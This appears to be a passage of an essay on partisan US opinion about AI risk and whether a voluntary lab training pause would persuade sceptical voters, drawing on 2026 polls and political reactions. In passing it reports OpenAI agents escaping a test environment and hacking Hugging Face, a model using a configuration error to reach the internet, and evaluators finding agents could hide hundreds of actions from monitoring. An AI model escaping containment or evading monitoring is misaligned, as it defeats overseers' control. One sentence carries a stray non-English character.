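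YouGov's question is the closest to the danger a lab would cite for pausing. In a survey reported in 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Over the next three years, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by 1 point among conservatives, so the gap grew mostly because liberals became more worried.

Conservatives' concern hardly changed, perhaps because they discounted news that alarmed liberals, as the theory of identity-protective cognition would predict. Or the news may have worried them while something else, such as President Trump's enthusiasm for AI, reassured them by about the same amount. The survey question also doesn't separate how likely people think extinction is from how much they think about it, so liberals could have become more concerned without thinking extinction was more likely.

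We can't isolate the effect of September 2026's warnings by comparing that month with 2023. Quinnipiac has asked at shorter intervals whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. On 30 September 2026, 53% of adults expected more harm, little changed from March. That is some evidence against a sudden shift in opinion, but the total can stay steady while opinion changes within the parties. In Pew's surveys about companies, 59% of all adults had little or no confidence both times, although that share rose by 6 points among Democrats and fell by 7 among Republicans.

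A series of polls also cannot show whether one party gives a warning less weight than the other. The gap between the parties can grow even when everyone treats the evidence fairly, as in Kahan's example of three Democrats and three Republicans, so a wider gap after a pause would not prove that the pause had failed as a signal to Republicans.

### Risk, regulation and trust in government

A voter may think AI is dangerous and still oppose a new law, or want strict rules while distrusting the officials who would enforce them. Polls have found party gaps of very different sizes on the danger of AI, support for regulation, and trust in regulators.

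Republicans and Democrats often want similar things from AI policy. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Labow reports that similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries. Democrats gave more weight to the environment, and Republicans to economic growth and competition with countries such as China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

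A lab that said it was pausing because it could not yet control a model would be appealing to a priority both parties share. Complaining about data centres' electricity use as well would raise a subject on which the parties differ, and Kahan's geoengineering experiment suggests that this could affect how people judge the lab's evidence about control.

The gap is wider when a question asks about the government's performance. In the October ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Some of that 26-point gap may reflect opinions of the president, since Democrats have a reason unrelated to AI to say that a Republican administration is not doing enough. Even so, a majority of Republicans also gave an answer critical of their own party's administration.

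Trust in government seems to depend heavily on who is in power. The party gap on Pew's question about the government moved by 29 points between 2024, under Joe Biden, and February 2026, under Trump. That was the largest shift in the second table. In an earlier Pew survey, from March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Both questions were about regulating AI, so the different answers seem to show how people felt about the regulators. If the presidency changed parties again, the gap on the government question might reverse even if people thought AI was just as dangerous as before.

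Neither party has convinced the public that it would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only about half of each party's own supporters preferred their party. In October, ABC found a slightly larger Democratic lead, 26% to 19%, but 49% trusted neither. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Because almost all voters in that poll chose one party or the other, it makes AI look much more partisan than the other polls do.

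### Which party trusts which lab

A lab's reputation may matter more to its pause than public opinion of AI in general. The best party comparison comes from the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the most visible US companies by reputation each year. Axios reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's scores in the two parties were 1 point apart. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

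Partisan gaps had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that all the AI firms except Anthropic had "shifted to the right", after a decade in which the public had seen large technology companies as progressive. By May 2026 Democrats were more suspicious than Republicans of most AI companies, so these companies were not heading for the position of environmental groups, which Republicans distrust and Democrats like.

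A lab's reputation with each party could affect how that party responds to a pause. OpenAI would start with a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats. Republicans are less worried about AI, so there is more room to persuade them. Democrats are already more worried, but might suspect the company of seeking favours from a Republican administration. Anthropic would start with nearly the same reputation in both parties. That is surprising, because it had angered the Trump administration earlier in 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Either most Republicans did not hear about the dispute or it did not change their opinion much.

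People may think well of a company and still doubt its warnings about risk. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, yet a few months later Republicans gave OpenAI a higher reputation score than Democrats did. The reputation ratings also came four months before the leaders of several labs called for slower development, so they cannot show whether those calls reduced support for any company among Republicans.

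Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, has more direct evidence on warnings. In a first round of research, it tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though all three were speaking against their commercial interests and Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump.

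That result supports the idea that identity limits the effect of an unexpected source, but it has other explanations. Conservatives may have been less concerned about the risk to begin with, or thought that the three men were advertising how powerful their products were. Nobody in the argument had given anything up, so the survey tested the effect of statements rather than of a costly signal. Engagious also found that people supported six proposed AI policies, including a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A lab may be able to win support for precautions from people who don't accept its reasons.

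The share of Americans who distrust AI executives is also much larger than any gap between the parties. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot, so most voters who doubted a lab's motives would not need a partisan reason. But 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. An outside body that confirmed a lab's reasons for pausing might therefore persuade some people who would not believe the lab's chief executive.

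### How AI compares with climate change

Climate change is the usual example of a scientific question that became partisan. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 they were more than 30 points apart. AI could follow the same path, but in 2025 it divided the parties far less. When YouGov asked that August about the most likely causes of human extinction, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, a gap of 44 points. The gap for AI was 6 points.

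In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that Americans' ideology and choice of media predicted their opinions of AI science much less well than their opinions of climate science or of science in general. The study surveyed a national panel of adults between 2023 and 2025. It asked whether they thought AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general were credible, prudent, unbiased and beneficial, and whether they thought each group corrected its mistakes. AI scientists did worst, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences.

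The result was mixed for an AI lab. Its researchers had a poor reputation, but as of 2025 that reputation differed little by party. People who think AI scientists are reckless might also be surprised to see them stop, and that surprise should make the pause more persuasive. However, the study ended before the events of 2026, and people may view university researchers differently from those at OpenAI.

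In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that Republicans grew sceptical of climate change more by reacting against Democratic leaders than by following their own. They compared American news coverage of climate change with Republican opinion over time. The coverage contained many messages from Democratic politicians, and Republican scepticism tended to grow after these messages became more common. Other explanations of how climate change divided the parties often concentrate on the companies and think tanks that cast doubt on the science.

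This evidence can't show whether party cues caused the scepticism. A proposal for an expensive climate law, for example, would have led Democrats to speak in its favour and Republicans to object to its cost, and scepticism could have risen without anyone reacting to a party cue. Still, the study suggests three conditions that could turn a scientific warning into a partisan one: politicians become prominent in news about it, the politicians who support it come mainly from one party, and voters in the other party notice.

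AI at least partly meets the first of these. By October 2026 Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence.

It is less clear that the warnings come mainly from one party. The most prominent ones in September 2026 came from company leaders. Some Republican politicians have also opposed their party over regulation. In 2025, according to Eichen and colleagues, 17 Republican governors opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The warnings would be more likely to meet this condition if journalists began quoting Democratic politicians instead of engineers and executives whenever they reported on AI risk.

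Many Republicans did not know Trump's position in mid-September. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 42% of them said he prioritized innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were unsure. Among Democrats, 63% said innovation and only 3% said safety. Republicans who disagree about where Trump stands can't all be following the same cue. His later statements may have made his position clearer.

So far, opinion on AI has moved differently from Republican opinion on climate change. Between 2023 and September 2026, conservatives' concern about extinction from AI stayed almost level, while liberals' concern rose. If either side was reacting against the other party's leader, it was more likely liberals, responding to a Republican president who promotes AI. Baxter-King and colleagues found a similar reaction among Democrats when Trump endorsed a Covid-19 vaccine. But liberals also had reasons to worry that were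 unrelated to Trump. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI.

Views on AI could also start to follow the older dispute over climate change if people came to see AI mainly as a cause of pollution. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reported that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about the environmental effects of every industry in its poll, though the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. Opposition to data centres does not yet fully follow the climate dispute. In the October ABC poll, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed a new one in their community.

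### Disagreement among Republicans

A gap between party averages can make each party look more united than it is. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause in AI development and 40% wanted it to continue. Among Harris voters, 28% wanted it to continue. In the ABC poll, 51% of Republicans said AI was good for society and 47% said it was bad. A pause would therefore match what many Republicans want and disappoint a sizeable minority of Democrats.

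The ABC poll also separated Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement from those who do not. About six in ten Republicans were in the MAGA group, and 80% of them approved of how Trump was handling AI. Among other Republicans, 49% approved and 50% disapproved. MAGA Republicans were the group most in favour of building more data centres in the country, but only 53% of them supported it.

These figures imply that about 68% of all Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI in October, compared with only 40% who approved of his AI policy in the *Trump and AI* survey a month earlier. The apparent rise may come entirely from how the two polls treated people without a firm view. In the September survey, 42% of Republicans said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. Among the September Republicans who had an opinion, 69% approved, nearly the same share as in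 October.

That 42% is large for a question about a party's own president. Of the same Republicans, 77% approved of how he was doing his job, and none were unsure. Many Republicans who approved of Trump had therefore not yet extended that approval to AI. They might be open to a lab's explanation of its pause, or they might adopt Trump's view once they heard it.

iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the ABC poll, notes that some Republican candidates in the 2026 midterm elections have distanced themselves from the administration's approach to AI, especially its support for data centres. As long as they do, Republican voters who worry about AI can find people in their own party who agree with them, so they have less of a group position to protect.

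### A worry that few voters rank highly

Voters can also hold alarming beliefs about AI without giving them much thought. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of them thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not put AI in their top two.

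"Don't care" may be too harsh a description of these people. Someone can leave AI out of her top two issues because she thinks nothing can be done about it, or because she can't pay her rent. Others may have told the pollster that extinction was likely without having considered it before. In that case, polls on extinction make people's views look more settled than they are, and the party gaps in those views may be easy to change.

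AI has probably become more important to voters since June. It was an issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan that autumn, though much of the argument was about data centres, which affect people's electricity bills and neighbourhoods. Voters can have strong opinions about a nearby data centre without having much of an opinion on whether a lab should delay a model.

People who have little interest in AI and have not made their views on it part of their political identity have little reason to defend those views, so they should be more willing to take a lab's pause at face value. But they may also rely on their party's position, as Cohen's students did, which would give the first politicians to comment on a pause unusual influence.

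## The 2026 calls to slow AI, and what a lab pause could do

In September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies called for slower development, and two days later President Trump called the danger a hoax. Most of the executives' statements required little sacrifice from them. But between August and the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed some of their training, so there are now real lab pauses to examine.

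### From the first warnings to the midterm elections

Alarm had been growing since July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That month 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter asking the government to build the means to slow development, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Then the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill humanity by the end of the decade", as Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reported.

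On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

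Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. He also said OpenAI would not go public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.

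Trump had dismissed fears of extinction two days before the essay appeared. On Sunday he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. On Monday 14 September he published a series of posts, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduced. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also wrote that the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had warned about climate change.

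David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his council on science and technology, wrote that he supported a decision to slow down if the labs' unreleased models were frightening enough. But he told the labs to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission or that their motive was "purely altruistic".

Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reported that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks such as AI-designed biological weapons. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed putting government auditors inside AI labs and creating a federal "kill switch". House Speaker Mike Johnson's position was closer to Trump's, and he said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

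Leading Democrats had taken up the issue just before Amodei's essay. Barack Obama urged his party to move AI to the centre of its agenda, including in the campaign for the 2028 nomination. Hillary Clinton said that AI was becoming too dangerous for partisanship and praised the Covid-19 vaccine programme of Trump's first term. That praise might have made Republicans listen, but she also told his government to "get off of the lies" in the same interview.

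Trump's position became less clear on 29 September, when he and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei said the accord's recommended steps were similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. A Republican who wanted to follow the president could now cite him both for calling the danger a hoax and for supporting precautions against it.

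Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November (Franzen, 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). AI was not the main reason. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. But voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi who called the issue a crucial or major factor were more likely to favour the Democrat.

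### What the companies gave up

Even a sincere promise can be easy to make, so the table lists only things that the companies did or postponed. The last column gives another explanation that a sceptic might offer, which may not be true.

| Date | Action | A sceptic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | It had to repair its security |
| 12 September | OpenAI put off its share offering until at least 2027 | The market might be better later |
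| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | One of them had just reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The product did not work properly |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed training its next model | It wanted favour with a Democratic Congress |

The August pause was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but a reader who doubted the company would want a figure for the cost or the delays.

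The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, and OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal had reported that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

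These actions are good evidence that OpenAI had trouble containing its models. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, because a company with an ordinary security problem might also stop work to fix it.

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's voluntary actions as "a demonstration of our belief" in Amodei's proposals for new laws, so he meant them as a costly signal. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable",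 but his company's decision fits the definition of a lab pause because it delayed training on safety grounds.

Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei says, leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Anthropic had released two new models earlier that month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), so it probably had little ready to release when it stopped general releases. The company had also gone public that month, and its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. A single day's price has many causes, but investors do not seem to have thought the delay would be ruinous.

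Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, so a sceptic can't dismiss it as a repair. It is easier to dismiss as politics, because the company announced it along with a plan for legislation, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. OpenAI's pauses look less political, but the company had a more obvious practical reason for them.

A small sacrifice can also disappoint people who already share the company's fears. Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wanted the car to stop, and his disappointment had nothing to do with defending a party that dismisses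 AI risk.

### Attacks on motive and attacks on group membership

Critics of the companies used two kinds of argument that can reduce a speaker's credibility: that he has something to gain (motive), and that he belongs to the other side (group membership). A sacrifice by the speaker can counter the first but may do little about the second.

Sacks attacked the labs' motives. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel.

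Fear of liability is a weak reason to ignore a lab's pause. A company fears being sued over a cyberattack only if it thinks its product might help cause one, so a pause motivated by that fear is still evidence of danger. In the running example, a lab that cared only about lawsuits might still be four times as likely to pause if the danger were real than if it were not. The ratio would be lower for the claim that AI could cause human extinction, since a company can fear lawsuits over much smaller disasters. The cartel accusation is a stronger reason to discount a pause, because companies that could profit by slowing down together would want to do so whether or not AI was dangerous.

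Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Speaking against one's own interest usually makes a source more believable, but Trump treated it as grounds for suspicion. When a speaker's known interests can't explain what he says, he may be sincere, foolish, or acting on an interest the audience hasn't discovered. Someone who already distrusts him will find foolishness or a hidden interest easier to believe than sincerity.

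Such suspicion was common before September and is not confined to Republicans. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the industry's bleak warnings "part fundraising". Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing before Anthropic's share offering. Trump's opponents questioned his motives too. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* pointed out that he had spent millions of dollars on shares in companies with AI projects.

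Trump attacked the group membership of the people behind the warnings by linking the warnings to climate change. He called them "Revolutionaries" for an evil cause and suggested that they worked for others who did not have America's interests in mind. A reader who accepts this doesn't need to examine a lab's finances, because he has already decided which side it is on. RedState's writer went on to discuss "climate scolds". The Defense Department posted a graphic that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members have worked on AI risk.

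The executives do not fit easily into the group Trump described. Musk had spent heavily to elect him. Altman had met Trump the week before at the Republican convention in Dallas, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Amodei was an easier target because Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration. Trump accused him by name of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

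Some of the criticism was about AI policy rather than the speakers. Johnson's argument about China does not depend on whether the labs are sincere. He later said that by "hoax" Trump had meant the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A voter who agrees with Johnson may believe every word of a lab's warning and still oppose a slowdown, so it would be a mistake to count that voter as someone whose identity had blocked the evidence.

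The experiments on party leaders and on ChatGPT's supposed bias suggested that a reputation for hostility to a group reduces a speaker's influence on its members more than disagreement from the group's leader does. If the same is true of a lab's pause, Trump could reduce its effect more by calling the lab part of the climate movement than by saying that AI is safe.

### Why the events can't measure the effect of a pause

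Nobody chose at random which Americans would hear about the labs' warnings in September 2026, so there was no comparison group. Those who heard about the warnings often heard Trump's reply and news of the Hugging Face attack at the same time.

If concern about AI rose by 3 points among Republicans that month, the attack might have added 8 points and the executives' warnings 2, while Trump's posts subtracted 7. Or the attack might have added 2 points, the warnings 1, and the posts nothing. Both combinations produce the same 3-point rise, so the rise alone can't show whether the party cue in Trump's posts had a strong effect or none.

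OpenAI revealed on 23 October that training had resumed. Researchers with a survey already in progress could compare people interviewed just before and just after that day, which might help a little in measuring how the news affected opinion. But OpenAI disclosed a serious flaw in widely used software at the same time. A day earlier, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Either disclosure could explain a change in opinion. Anthropic's delay raises the same difficulty, since Amodei announced it in an essay that also proposed new laws.

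ABC News reported that stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's first essay because slower development could reduce demand for chips and data centres. Those investors may have taken the executives seriously, but they were predicting how much companies would spend, so the fall doesn't show whether they thought AI was dangerous.

Focus groups run by Engagious come closer to testing the warnings themselves. The firm held two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were "dial tests", in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In the first round, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives. In the second, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. It reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and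 said that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to participants. Most had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

This is weak evidence. Engagious gave no sample sizes, ran the two rounds weeks apart, and did not randomly assign participants to scripts. Engagious also changed other parts of the message between rounds. For example, it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result.

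Still, the results suggest that a lab should explain what it saw rather than rely on its chief executive's reputation. After hearing about the risks, conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept regulation, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. They objected to slowing down alone, so a lab would have to address that concern even if they trusted it completely.

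### An illustrative projection

Whether threatened groups show a weaker effect or a backlash matters more for the gap between groups than for average opinion. Suppose that news of a pause raises concern about AI by 10 points on a 100-point scale among people who do not feel that it threatens their group. Suppose 30% of the public do feel threatened, and that they started out no more worried than everyone else. These numbers are invented, except the 28%, which comes from the ChatGPT experiment.

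| Response in the threatened group | Change in that group | Change in the public's average | Growth of the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% attenuation | +7.2 | +9.2 | 2.8 |
| No effect | 0 | +7.0 | 10 |
| Backlash | −5 | +5.5 | 15 |

The average in the first row is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7.2 = 9.16, and the other averages are calculated the same way. Even with backlash, the pause makes the public more worried on average. The threatened group would have to move back by more than 23 points to cancel the effect on everyone else. But the gap grows more than five times as much with backlash as with attenuation.

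The size of the threatened group affects how much the average changes, but not how much the gap grows. If half of the public felt threatened, the average would rise by 8.6, 5 or 2.5 points.

A national average can hide what happens within a party. Suppose each party has the support of 45% of the public, and all the threatened people support one of them, making up two-thirds of its supporters. With 28% attenuation, average concern in that party still rises by about 8 points. With backlash, it does not rise, because the 10-point increase among one-third of the party cancels the 5-point fall among the other two-thirds. A senator from that party who paid attention only to his own supporters would conclude that the pause had changed nothing, even though national concern had risen by 5.5 points.

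He might have good reason to ignore the national figure. In a safe seat, his main risk is losing a primary, and if the threatened supporters are also the most likely to vote in it, his primary voters may have become less worried. A wide gap between the parties also makes the issue useful for attacking the other side. This could happen to a Republican if the lab seemed close to Democrats, or to a Democrat if it seemed close to Trump.

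Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that after the midterms, Democrats control which bills reach a vote in Congress, but Trump can still veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A federal law on AI therefore needs either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans, and neither depends directly on what the average American thinks.

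However, officials don't always divide the way their supporters do. A candidate in a close general election needs voters from outside his party. Few people vote mainly on AI, so a senator may be able to support a precaution that some of his supporters dislike without losing his seat. With attenuation, both groups become more worried even as they move apart, so an official in either party has more reason to act.

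### What might help a lab persuade the sceptical party

A lab could try to pause together with companies that have different political reputations. Altman and Musk's support for Amodei made it harder to present the September warnings as one company's political project, and Republicans rate OpenAI's reputation higher than Democrats do. The three men's warnings did not convince the conservatives in the Engagious groups, but a joint pause might be more persuasive.

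Having more labs pause would not help much by itself. In the running example, a voter who starts at 20% and strongly suspects a lab of political motives ends at 23% after it pauses. If a second lab that she trusts also pauses for its own reasons, she ends at about 54%. The trusted lab alone would have taken her to 50%, so the suspect lab adds only about 4 points. A joint pause would therefore help most if each party's voters trusted at least one of the labs taking part.

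A pause is also less convincing when no company gives up an advantage by joining it. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes it easier for them to agree to but weakens it as a signal. Joint action also invites Sacks's accusation about a cartel, particularly as Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption. And the companies may not stay united. In late November Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reported.

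A lab could instead ask someone from the sceptical party to confirm that its reasons are good. Experiments on health care and climate change give some evidence that people are more persuaded by messengers from their own party. Thune and Obernolte were already working on AI risk with Democrats. But a politician who defends a lab too often may start to look like its representative.

Sacks might be a useful witness because he said in advance what he would accept. A lab that slows down alone, without asking for an antitrust exemption or a new regulator, has done what he told it to do. He could still say it was afraid of lawsuits, but he would find it harder to call the decision wrong. Anthropic's delay only partly met his terms, because Amodei used the same essay to ask Congress for five kinds of regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI company, responded by attacking the proposed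 laws, which he thought would let the largest firms write the rules and shut out competitors. If a lab announced its pause first and its policy proposals some weeks later, critics would find it harder to treat the pause as lobbying, but the lab would也 lose a good chance to have its proposals heard.

Trump could probably reassure more Republicans than Sacks could, so a lab might describe its pause as carrying out the accord he signed. But Democrats might then trust the lab less. Many became less willing to take a Covid-19 vaccine when they learned Trump had endorsed it.

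Outside verification is the best answer to doubts about motive. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. According to Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei*, a METR assessment published that month found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the historical rate, mainly because AI was helping with research. This independently supports one of his stated reasons for slowing down. METR and Redwood also showed that evaluators can embarrass a company that lets them in. They reported that OpenAI's agents could have kept hundreds of their own actions from being monitored, and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

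To make a pause more convincing, though, evaluators would need to confirm more than a lab's general safety practices. They would also have to report which test results led to the pause, whether the lab left its computers idle or used them for another model, and what it would otherwise have done. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi observed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are not obvious. Only someone with access to the company's internal plans could tell whether it had made a sacrifice voluntarily.

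A voter who rejects the lab as a member of the other side may reject its evaluators too. Critics could easily label the evaluators "effective altruists". Government scientists would be harder to dismiss that way, but voters might doubt them when the president is from the other party. A liberal woman in one of the Engagious groups asked who was regulating the regulators.

### Democrats who distrust technology executives

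Democrats can also defend their group's beliefs. Many already think that AI is dangerous, so a pause does not threaten that belief, but they may resist the idea that a rich executive has acted responsibly.

Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, expressed this distrust from outside the parties. Truthout quoted her as saying that nobody could really trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should take seriously their admission that the technology is dangerous. This can be reasonable, because she can believe an admission against interest without thinking well of the person who makes it. But "billionaires" describes a group, and distrust of a group can persist despite good evidence about one of its members.

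Amodei wanted companies to act voluntarily while governments prepared laws, and he called on governments to make other frontier labs admit evaluators. The left-wing outlet Truthout wrote that the companies had asked for self-regulation instead of government oversight, while Trump attacked the same people for asking for regulation. Each focused on the half of Amodei's position that their own side was more likely to dislike. Two examples can't show how ordinary voters read the essay, but they suggest how the same announcement could seem hostile to both parties.

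A fair test of bias is whether Democrats also respond to reassuring news. A Democrat who becomes more worried when OpenAI pauses should become somewhat less worried if it resumes after making good repairs. In October she had good reason to remain cautious, because METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. But if she would dismiss the same repairs after they had been verified, simply because a technology company had made them, she would be treating evidence much like a Republican who dismisses every warning as a climate activist's hoax.

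Researchers should therefore ask separately how dangerous people think AI is and how much they trust the lab. For example, a pause might raise Democrats' concern by 10 points but leave their trust in the company unchanged. A lab that measured only concern would think it had gained their trust, and might not expect them to doubt its claim that its next model was safe.
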